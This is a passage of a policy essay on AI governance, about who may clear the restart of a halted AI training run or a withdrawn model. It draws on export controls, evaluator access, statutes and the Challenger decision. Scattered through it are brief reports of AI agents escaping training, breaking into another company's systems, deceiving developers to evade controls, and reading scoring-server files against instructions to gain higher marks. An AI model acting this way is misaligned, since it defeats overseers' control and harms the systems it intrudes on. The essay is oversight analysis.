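The June 26 step suited the danger Lutnick had cited. Restricting a model to approved American organizations directly addresses the risk that Chinese or Russian intelligence will use it. On June 30 he allowed worldwide access to Fable 5, with a classifier aimed at one bypass technique. A foreign agency could look for another, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses. The classifier resembles the cancelled password in the invented case, though Fable 5 also had other safeguards.

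The promise about future models had nothing to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to bring back. It may well be good policy, but Lutnick obtained it while Anthropic's best models were wholly or partly switched off. An approver who can ask for unrelated concessions has the kind of leverage a suspicious manager might have seen in the union's stop at Hanford.

Much of this never became public. The government didn't publish the June 12 order. Reporters saw the two later letters, and Lutnick announced the withdrawal of the controls in a post on X that cited his bureau's evaluation of the risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments have not been disclosed, the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, and the main public account of CAISI's view is one sentence in Anthropic's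 post. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, but outsiders can't tell what would count as breaking them.

Even so, the public knew who had approved the return of Fable 5, and someone outside the company had tested the repair beforehand. OpenAI's accounts of its restarts that summer included neither detail. Fable 5 also returned in less than three weeks, compared with 20 months for the 737 MAX.

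### GPT-5.6 and the permission nobody gave

OpenAI faced a milder intervention at about the same time. In late June, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

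OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company gave the model to around 20 companies on June 26. OpenAI sent officials the customers' names and the officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it saw this as the best route to a wider release within weeks, but didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9.

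Accounts differ on whether anyone approved that release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official pointed to President Trump's executive order of June 2, describing it as a bar on mandatory licensing. The clause that Perez quotes is narrower, providing only that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a licensing requirement. It leaves the government's other powers untouched, and Lutnick used one of them against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

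When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary route. OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its best models overnight, so it can't have felt entirely free to decline.

An unofficial approval is worse than a formal one. OpenAI would have had no refusal to appeal, and if the release had gone badly, no official would have had to explain why they were satisfied with the tests.

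### What the statutes cover

Lutnick had to adapt an export rule because US law contains little else he could have used, and Perez's survey shows that other countries' AI laws have gaps too. The survey covers forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. It excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and bans on particular outputs, such as deepfakes. Perez doesn't claim the list is complete.

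An instrument counts as having a binding stopping requirement if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires developers to include a way to stop the system. Seven of the forty qualify: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures on AI services, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The share is low partly because Perez counted thirteen largely similar state laws on companion chatbots separately. Counting them as one would make the share seven of 28.

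Most of the seven affect a service or its use but leave the underlying system running. The California act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Vietnam's law divides responsibilities most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment. But Perez found no instrument, in Vietnam or anywhere else, that specifies who may authorize a return to service or on what evidence.

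The EU has the strongest power over the companies that train the largest models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider would presumably need the Commission to lift the requirement before offering the model again. However, the power concerns a model's availability on the market, so the Commission could not use it to keep an unreleased model's training run stopped.

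Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. Each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and therefore when the model may return.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include some in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Neither act gives anyone the power to stop a model or refuse a restart. In the invented case, even if the agents' actions had been reportable in California, the manager could still have restarted the run at ten and filed the report two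 weeks later.

Perez's survey doesn't cover Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI supports. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, groups the bill with the California and New York acts as a source of common safeguards, but he mentions no power over restarts. This is only weak evidence that the bill contains no such power, though Lehane would probably have discussed a measure that let a state official keep OpenAI's training runs stopped.

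The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a defined incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have to decide within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill sets no conditions for resuming. California's PAUSE Act, which failed to become law, included a restart rule. If a chatbot user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator, who would have been an employee or agent of the company, had reviewed the signs and decided what to do.

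Perez wants emergency orders to specify the conditions for resumption and who may certify that the company has met them. Each order would also expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it on fresh evidence. Expiry protects a company from an official who stops a model and then neglects the case, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous system resume by missing the renewal deadline. For severe dangers, the order should stay in force even if the agency misses a deadline, as a clinical hold does.

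### What evaluators can see, publish and block

An outside approver doesn't have to be a government. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI developers admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access to its systems. He also proposed checkpoints, under which developers would agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they had met stated conditions. A checkpoint works much like a clearance rule, and someone would have to judge whether the conditions had been met. But as Perez observes, these proposals concern the pace of development and leave open how to stop a system already running.

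Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluator arrangement without waiting for its rivals. The company had already hosted one embedded exercise, in which METR evaluators attacked its systems to find weaknesses, and in June it had promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement on the day the essay appeared.

Outside evaluators can keep a halted run stopped only if they have a veto over restarting it. Access lets them read the logs and test the models, and a right to publish lets them tell the public what they found. With these powers alone, they can embarrass a company that restarts too early, but usually only after the restart.

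METR had unusually good access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements.

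However, any of the four companies could have dropped out partway without the public knowing, and each could remove its private information from the report. METR also acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies, and that this influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this. An evaluator with a veto would feel the same pressure much more strongly if the company that had invited it in wanted to restart quickly.

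| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Veto over resumption or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on Fable 5 | Safeguards before and after the repair | Anthropic summarized its view | None reported; the Commerce Secretary decided |
| CAISI, on GPT-5.6 | Testing before the wide release | None reported | None, according to the White House |
| METR, at four companies in early 2026 | Internal models and private information | Its own report, with private information subject to redaction | None described |
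| METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI in July and August | Code, documents and technical staff | A summary that OpenAI could redact | None described |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on September 29, doesn't add a veto over restarts. The accord is voluntary and doesn't address halting a system. It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. A company could follow all of these recommendations and still restart a run while the auditor was writing to the committee. Having both an auditor and a committee would still be useful, because the company could easily require the committee to hear from the auditor before allowing certain restarts.

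### Requiring an outsider's agreement

The main reason to give an outsider a veto is that advice may come too late or have no effect. METR and Redwood published their findings about OpenAI's monitoring three weeks after frontier training had restarted. Anthropic, by contrast, had a strong reason to get its new classifier tested before the relaunch, because Lutnick could keep Fable 5 off the market until he was satisfied. A veto would also give some protection to people harmed when a restart goes wrong. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's agents resumed work in July, a few days before they broke into its systems.

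A developer could give a named outside evaluator a veto over resuming training by contract, without a new law. It could agree in advance that after an escape, training stays stopped until the evaluator has retested the repairs. The evaluator would need enough staff to respond quickly. Otherwise, a veto meant to block dangerous repairs would also delay good ones.

Companies have good reason to worry about secrecy, because anyone who judges a restart has to see how the company trains the model and where its defences are weak, and a leak could help competitors or attackers. This justifies vetting the evaluators, but it is a weak reason to deny a veto to those who already have access, since they would learn few extra secrets by gaining one. If they vetoed a restart, they could give their detailed technical reasons to the board alone.

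The evaluator's income is harder to deal with. If the developer pays for the review, or can decline to invite the evaluator back, the evaluator may lose future work by refusing to approve resumption. The developer could sign a multi-year contract that it can't end during a halt. Better still, several developers could pay into a common fund whose managers choose the evaluator.

California's legislature had passed two relevant bills by September. AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors, and SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified organizations to assess AI risks. OpenAI backed both, though Lehane would rather have Congress require independent assessments nationally.

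A government agency doesn't need the developer's money, but political appointees may run it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations with access to Mythos 5 at any time. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, described the result as an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

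Under such a system, an official could hold back a company that had criticized the president and clear a friendlier one with the same flaw. Without published criteria, the first company would struggle to prove that it was treated unfairly. Whether or not anything like that happened in June, the government should publish its criteria, give written reasons and allow an appeal to someone who doesn't work for the official who refused. It should also publish CAISI's findings, with sensitive details removed, so that people can see when the Secretary's decision departs from them.

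A halt also leaves rivals free to continue. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, but the June order covered only Anthropic's models. Keeping one model off the market protects few people if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Whoever clears a release should therefore ask what the model adds to what is already available. This is also the first criterion in Anthropic's proposed scale for rating bypasses.

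This reasoning is much weaker when the halt follows an escape during training. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make the escaped agents any safer, and the company they broke into is no better off because another developer's agents might have done the same. The halted developer may still fall behind companies that no rule covers, which is a good reason to apply the same restart rule to every developer of comparable models, as far as the law can reach. But the evaluator has to decide whether this particular run is safe to resume.

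## How instant override empties a halt right, and what prevents it

A company can give its engineers the right to halt a run, appoint a careful reviewer to clear restarts, and still let the run's manager lift any halt immediately without giving a reason. Much the same runs would then go ahead as if the engineers had no right to halt anything. The argument for this has four steps, some better supported than others.

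### The argument, step by step

The manager loses time while his run is stopped, so he will tend to lift any halt he wouldn't have imposed himself. The halts that last are the ones he agrees with. He would probably have stopped those runs if the engineer had sent him a message, so her right to halt gives her no more influence than a message would.

When the engineer halts a run, she also wakes people up and annoys her boss. Once she expects the run to be back within the hour, she has little reason to put up with that, and she stops halting runs. Executives then notice that halts have become rare and conclude that the runs have become safer.

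The first step is a little unfair to managers, many of whom would be alarmed to learn what the engineer saw. But the argument holds even for a manager who isn't reckless, as long as he sometimes makes mistakes and they more often favor his schedule.

The second step leaves out what even a short halt can do. Twenty minutes may be enough to cut agents off in the middle of an attack. To restart the run, the manager also has to enter a command under his own name, which will make some managers hesitate. A halt he can override therefore still works as an alarm, but it gives little protection against a danger that remains when the run resumes, such as a habit the model has learned.

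The evidence is weakest for the third step, because people also fail to stop things when nobody would overrule them. Airline pilots must abandon a landing approach that has become unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to research Perez cites. He also describes a man who was trapped in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and the man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

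People may therefore halt work too rarely because of habit or poor training, as well as because of overrides. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that airlines train junior crew members to assert themselves, and an AI developer that abolished overrides might still need to do the same.

The last step follows only if executives consider nothing but the number of halts. They could check that number by asking staff anonymously how often they had wanted to halt something and hadn't.

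### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that the seals in a joint of the right booster rocket had failed to hold back hot gas. The night before the launch, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching. Its managers reversed that recommendation after a private discussion of about half an hour.

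The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers worried that the cold would stiffen the O-rings that sealed the joint and slow them in closing the gap. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and hot gas had got past some of them. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

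NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center disliked Thiokol's recommendation against launching. George Hardy, a senior engineering official there, said he was appalled but wouldn't recommend a launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto as long as it stuck to its recommendation.

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described what happened next in his testimony to the Presidential Commission. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, began by saying that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad and Boisjoly showed photographs of the earlier damage, but each stopped when he saw that his objections were having no effect. Mason then asked Lund to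 take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster rejoined the teleconference and read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. But Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said that it had, according to a hearing transcript the commission published. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

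The managers also had technical arguments. Tests suggested that a badly damaged O-ring could still seal, and gas had leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold was uncertain. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger. Lund later admitted that he had ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail, although Thiokol normally had to show that the booster was ready to fly.

The Challenger case only partly supports the argument about overrides. The engineers could recommend against a launch but had no right to halt it, and McDonald kept arguing until the NASA officials with him told him it wasn't his concern. But Boisjoly testified that he saw no point in doing more once the managers had decided. The silence after Reinartz's question also fits the prediction that people stop objecting when they expect to lose.

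The officials with final authority over the launch didn't know about the dispute. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered settled at his level. The launch director later testified that he wouldn't have launched had he known. He had a motive to say so after the disaster, but the commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

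### Overrides that nobody has to announce

Everyone in the room knew about Mason's decision, but Mulloy had been lifting a restriction on the same boosters for months without his superiors noticing. After an earlier flight damaged a secondary O-ring, he imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flying until someone resolved or waived the problem. He then waived it for six launches in a row. Neither Aldrich nor the headquarters official above him knew the constraint existed.

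When a manager openly overrides a halt, others know who did it and can question that person. A manager can also get work restarted without appearing to overrule anyone.

Someone can get around a halt by restarting the work piece by piece. For example, twenty agents go back to work to check the repair, then a hundred, then the rest, and each addition looks too small to need clearance. An approver can prevent this by setting the conditions for every step in advance.

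A manager can get around a halt by redefining the halted work. Marshall's booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the reporting system that would have alerted Aldrich. A manager at an AI developer could call the restart an evaluation, or submit the same job under a new name. OpenAI's Control Room stops a job by its identifying number, so the halt would also have to cover the same work under any new number.

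He can find another reviewer, perhaps by waiting for the next person on the rota. Mason did something similar without replacing anyone, because Lund had refused as an engineer but then agreed as a manager.

Someone who can override a halt can also change the criteria for restarting. NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the flaw in the booster joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk, according to the Presidential Commission's history of the design. A company can also change its criteria openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Reviewers can change them too. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, which is generally a fair complaint. A developer can protect both sides by writing down the conditions for restart soon after the halt and recording who agreed to any change.

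### Going around the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main early investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Two reported episodes suggest how executives might avoid such a board without overruling it. Both involved releases, but a company could avoid a restart review the same way.

Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes a case from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Microsoft may not have thought that a test in its own search engine counted as a release.

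The New Yorker's investigation has a solid basis in internal documents and more than 100 interviews, though it is unclear how much of that evidence concerns the India test. Windows Central reported that Altman had not shared information about the test and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, but it is unclear how much of the story that denial covers.

The second episode comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk was an early investor in the company and now runs its rival xAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

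Murati spoke under penalty of perjury, so her account deserves more weight than an anonymous remark. But she is a single witness describing a private conversation, and she now runs a competing company. Her testimony also concerns what Altman told her and doesn't establish that the model was released without a review. OpenAI argues that Musk's suit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

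If Murati is right, Altman could bypass the board without overruling it, just by saying that the model fell outside its remit. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to The Verge's report of the trial, carried by techyes (2026). A company could make that check routine by requiring anyone who claims an exemption from review to show written confirmation from the person who granted it.

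### What an override does to the error rate

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a second person's agreement is required or merely sufficient. Suppose that each approver wrongly clears 30% of unsafe restarts and wrongly refuses 20% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Unsafe restarts cleared | Safe restarts refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver decides | 30% | 20% |
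| Both of two must agree | 9% | 36% |
| Either of two may clear | 51% | 4% |

If both must agree to a restart, they restart an unsafe run only when both are wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. They restart 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of safe runs and leave the other 36% stopped.

An override right corresponds to the last row, because the run resumes if either the reviewer or the manager clears it. An unsafe run then stays stopped only when both refuse to clear it, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Adding a reviewer whom the manager can override therefore leads the company to restart more unsafe runs than if either person decided alone.

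This assumes that the manager is as careful as the reviewer. If he can override the reviewer and clears everything, every unsafe run restarts and the reviewer's opinion makes no difference. If both must agree, the same manager does no harm, because the reviewer's refusals still stand and the error rates return to 30% and 20%. A company that requires both signatures therefore doesn't need to work out how biased its managers are.

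The same arithmetic applies to a manager who looks for a friendlier reviewer. If he can ask a second reviewer after the first refuses, he gets an unsafe run cleared 51% of the time. With a third reviewer, that rises to about 66%.

A second signature helps only if the second approver judges independently. If she signs whenever the first approver does, the rates return to 30% and 20%. If she copies him half the time and judges independently the other half, they are 19.5% and 28%. Real approvers probably fall somewhere between copying and full independence, since they tend to read the same logs and hear the same explanation from the manager.

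When most halts are false alarms, the second signature also blocks more safe restarts for each unsafe one it prevents. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests to restart are unsafe. Adding the second signature prevents about four unsafe restarts and wrongly refuses about 13 safe ones. If only five of the 100 are unsafe, it prevents about one and wrongly refuses 15 safe ones. A wrong refusal usually delays the restart by a few days while the team gathers better evidence. That delay is reasonable after an escape, but not after every disk failure.

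### The safeguards and their costs

A minimum hold keeps the run stopped for a fixed period, say 24 hours, whatever the manager thinks of the halt. It gives the reviewer time to start reading and the engineer time to sleep. Thiokol's engineers had been trying since October to get better data on how the O-rings behaved, and they couldn't get any in half an hour. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers the time before a pause and doesn't set a minimum hold afterwards.

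With a hold, every false alarm delays the project by a day, which could make an engineer who is only half sure more reluctant to halt. The company can let the hold end early if she and someone outside the project agree that the alarm was false. A hold alone also gives little protection, because a manager with full power to restart can wait for it to end.

Excluding people with a stake in the schedule from the decision deals directly with the manager's interest. They should still give evidence, without a vote, so that the company doesn't lose their knowledge. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for technical disagreements, in which three people review the case, ideally people with relevant expertise from outside the objector's chain of command.

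Deciding what counts as a stake is harder. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, reports that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. If a seat on that board disqualified them, only two directors could vote. A developer can at least exclude everyone whose pay or reputation depends on the launch date, and accept that weaker interests will remain.

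Written reasons take perhaps an hour to produce and give investigators something to examine later, but they aren't enough on their own. Kilminster signed Thiokol's written reasons for launching and faxed them to NASA before midnight. Marshall's director, William Lucas, saw the document at about five the next morning and took the matter to be settled. To be useful, the written decision should repeat the engineer's concern in her own words, answer it, and name anyone who still objects. Some managers will write guardedly because they expect a lawyer to read the decision, so the reviewer should also be able to question them.

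The second approver should record their own view before seeing the first approver's. The software can enforce the two-person requirement by keeping a job stopped until both people have released it. Requiring a second approval leads to more refusals, and the company has to pay for a second person who can understand the evidence and is available when needed.

Automatic notice to the board or an outside body would have addressed the failure of communication before Challenger's launch. Software should send the notice, because a manager who decides what to report to superiors may sincerely believe, as Mulloy did, that the matter is closed. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a precedent, CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. It later used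 automated delivery to reach every recipient at once.

The company should send notices only for serious halts, so that directors keep reading them. The notices should leave out technical details, because one sent outside the company could reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. The notice has to arrive before the restart, and the recipient needs the power to extend the hold, or she will only learn what has already happened.

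### When nobody answers

The default rule determines who has to chase busy people for an answer. If an unanswered halt lapses, the engineer has to do it, and if the halt continues, the manager does. The manager is much better placed to do this because he knows the run is down, wants it restarted and can call a director, whereas the people a bad restart would harm usually don't know about the decision.

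Suppose that a single approver with the error rates above leaves a quarter of requests unanswered. If unanswered halts lapse, 47.5% of unsafe runs restart, compared with 22.5% if the halts continue. Continuing the halts also raises the share of safe runs that stay stopped from 15% to 40%. Most of that increase is temporary because the manager will keep asking until he gets an answer, whereas an unsafe run that restarted because nobody answered is already running.

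If unanswered halts continue, work that no powerful person wants back can stay stopped too long. A small safety experiment, for example, could stay halted for months because its only supporter has moved to another team. To reduce this risk, the company can pass an unanswered request to the next person after two days, while keeping the run halted until someone approves it. Norway's rule similarly keeps a representative's halt in force until the labour inspectorate decides.

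A quick review would also guard against the sabotage that Hastings-Woodhouse's one-hour limit is meant to prevent, without letting a genuine halt lapse because a senior person was asleep.

Silence in a meeting can also be mistaken for agreement. Reinartz asked everyone on the teleconference whether they disagreed and heard nothing, although at least two engineers, Boisjoly and Thompson, still disagreed. A better rule would have required him to ask each of them by name and count silence as a refusal.

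### Management's case for keeping an override

Managers can reasonably say that some halts are dangerous. Perez explains that an abrupt shutdown of a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Halting an AI system can also leave behind scheduled tasks and half-finished instructions. If a hospital's security team is using a model to fight off an attack, shutting it off could do more harm than leaving it on for another hour.

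This is a good argument for a narrow emergency override. The manager should be able to run only what is needed to reach a safe state, the permission should expire within hours, and the board should hear of it immediately. An ordinary training run would almost never qualify, because stopping one is seldom dangerous.

The manager and the reviewer may also deadlock over evidence that can't settle the question. Someone senior then has to hear both and decide by a set date, and may well side with the manager. That decision is still an override, but the manager can't grant it himself.

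Executives also argue that whoever answers for the company should have the last word. Boisjoly accepted this in principle, telling the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. A flat ban on overrides could also push managers towards the quiet methods, which leave nobody accountable. In 2006, NASA's Administrator overruled two senior advisers after a two-day review and defended the decision in public. An engineer who loses that kind of argument can still think it worth halting the next run.

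### The halted run under these rules

In the invented case, the engineer halts the run at 2 a.m. and writes that agents opened files on the scoring server against instructions and that the cause is unknown. The software immediately sends her note to the reviewer and the board committee's staff, and the hold lasts until 2 a.m. the next day.

At nine the manager asks to restart at ten. He describes the leaked password and the repair, but the form also requires a response to the engineer's sentence about the cause, and he can't give one. He suggests putting twenty agents back to work to see whether the repair holds. The test is sensible, but it would resume some of the halted work, so he needs the reviewer's agreement. She agrees on the condition that the agents run in a sealed environment with a copy of the server.

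The hold ends at two the next morning, while the reviewer is still reading. The run stays down because the end of the hold only allows the approvers to decide whether to restart it. That afternoon she finds that the scoring program gave higher marks to agents that had read the files. She asks for the scoring to be fixed and refuses to restart from the latest saved copy, but will accept one from four days earlier.

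The manager thinks this is excessive and can appeal to a director who has no part in the launch. The director has a day to rule in writing, with the engineer's and the reviewer's objections attached. If the director upholds the reviewer, the halt will have taken up about one of the manager's three remaining weeks. If the engineer had misread the logs, she and the reviewer could have said so at half past nine, and the run would have resumed by ten.
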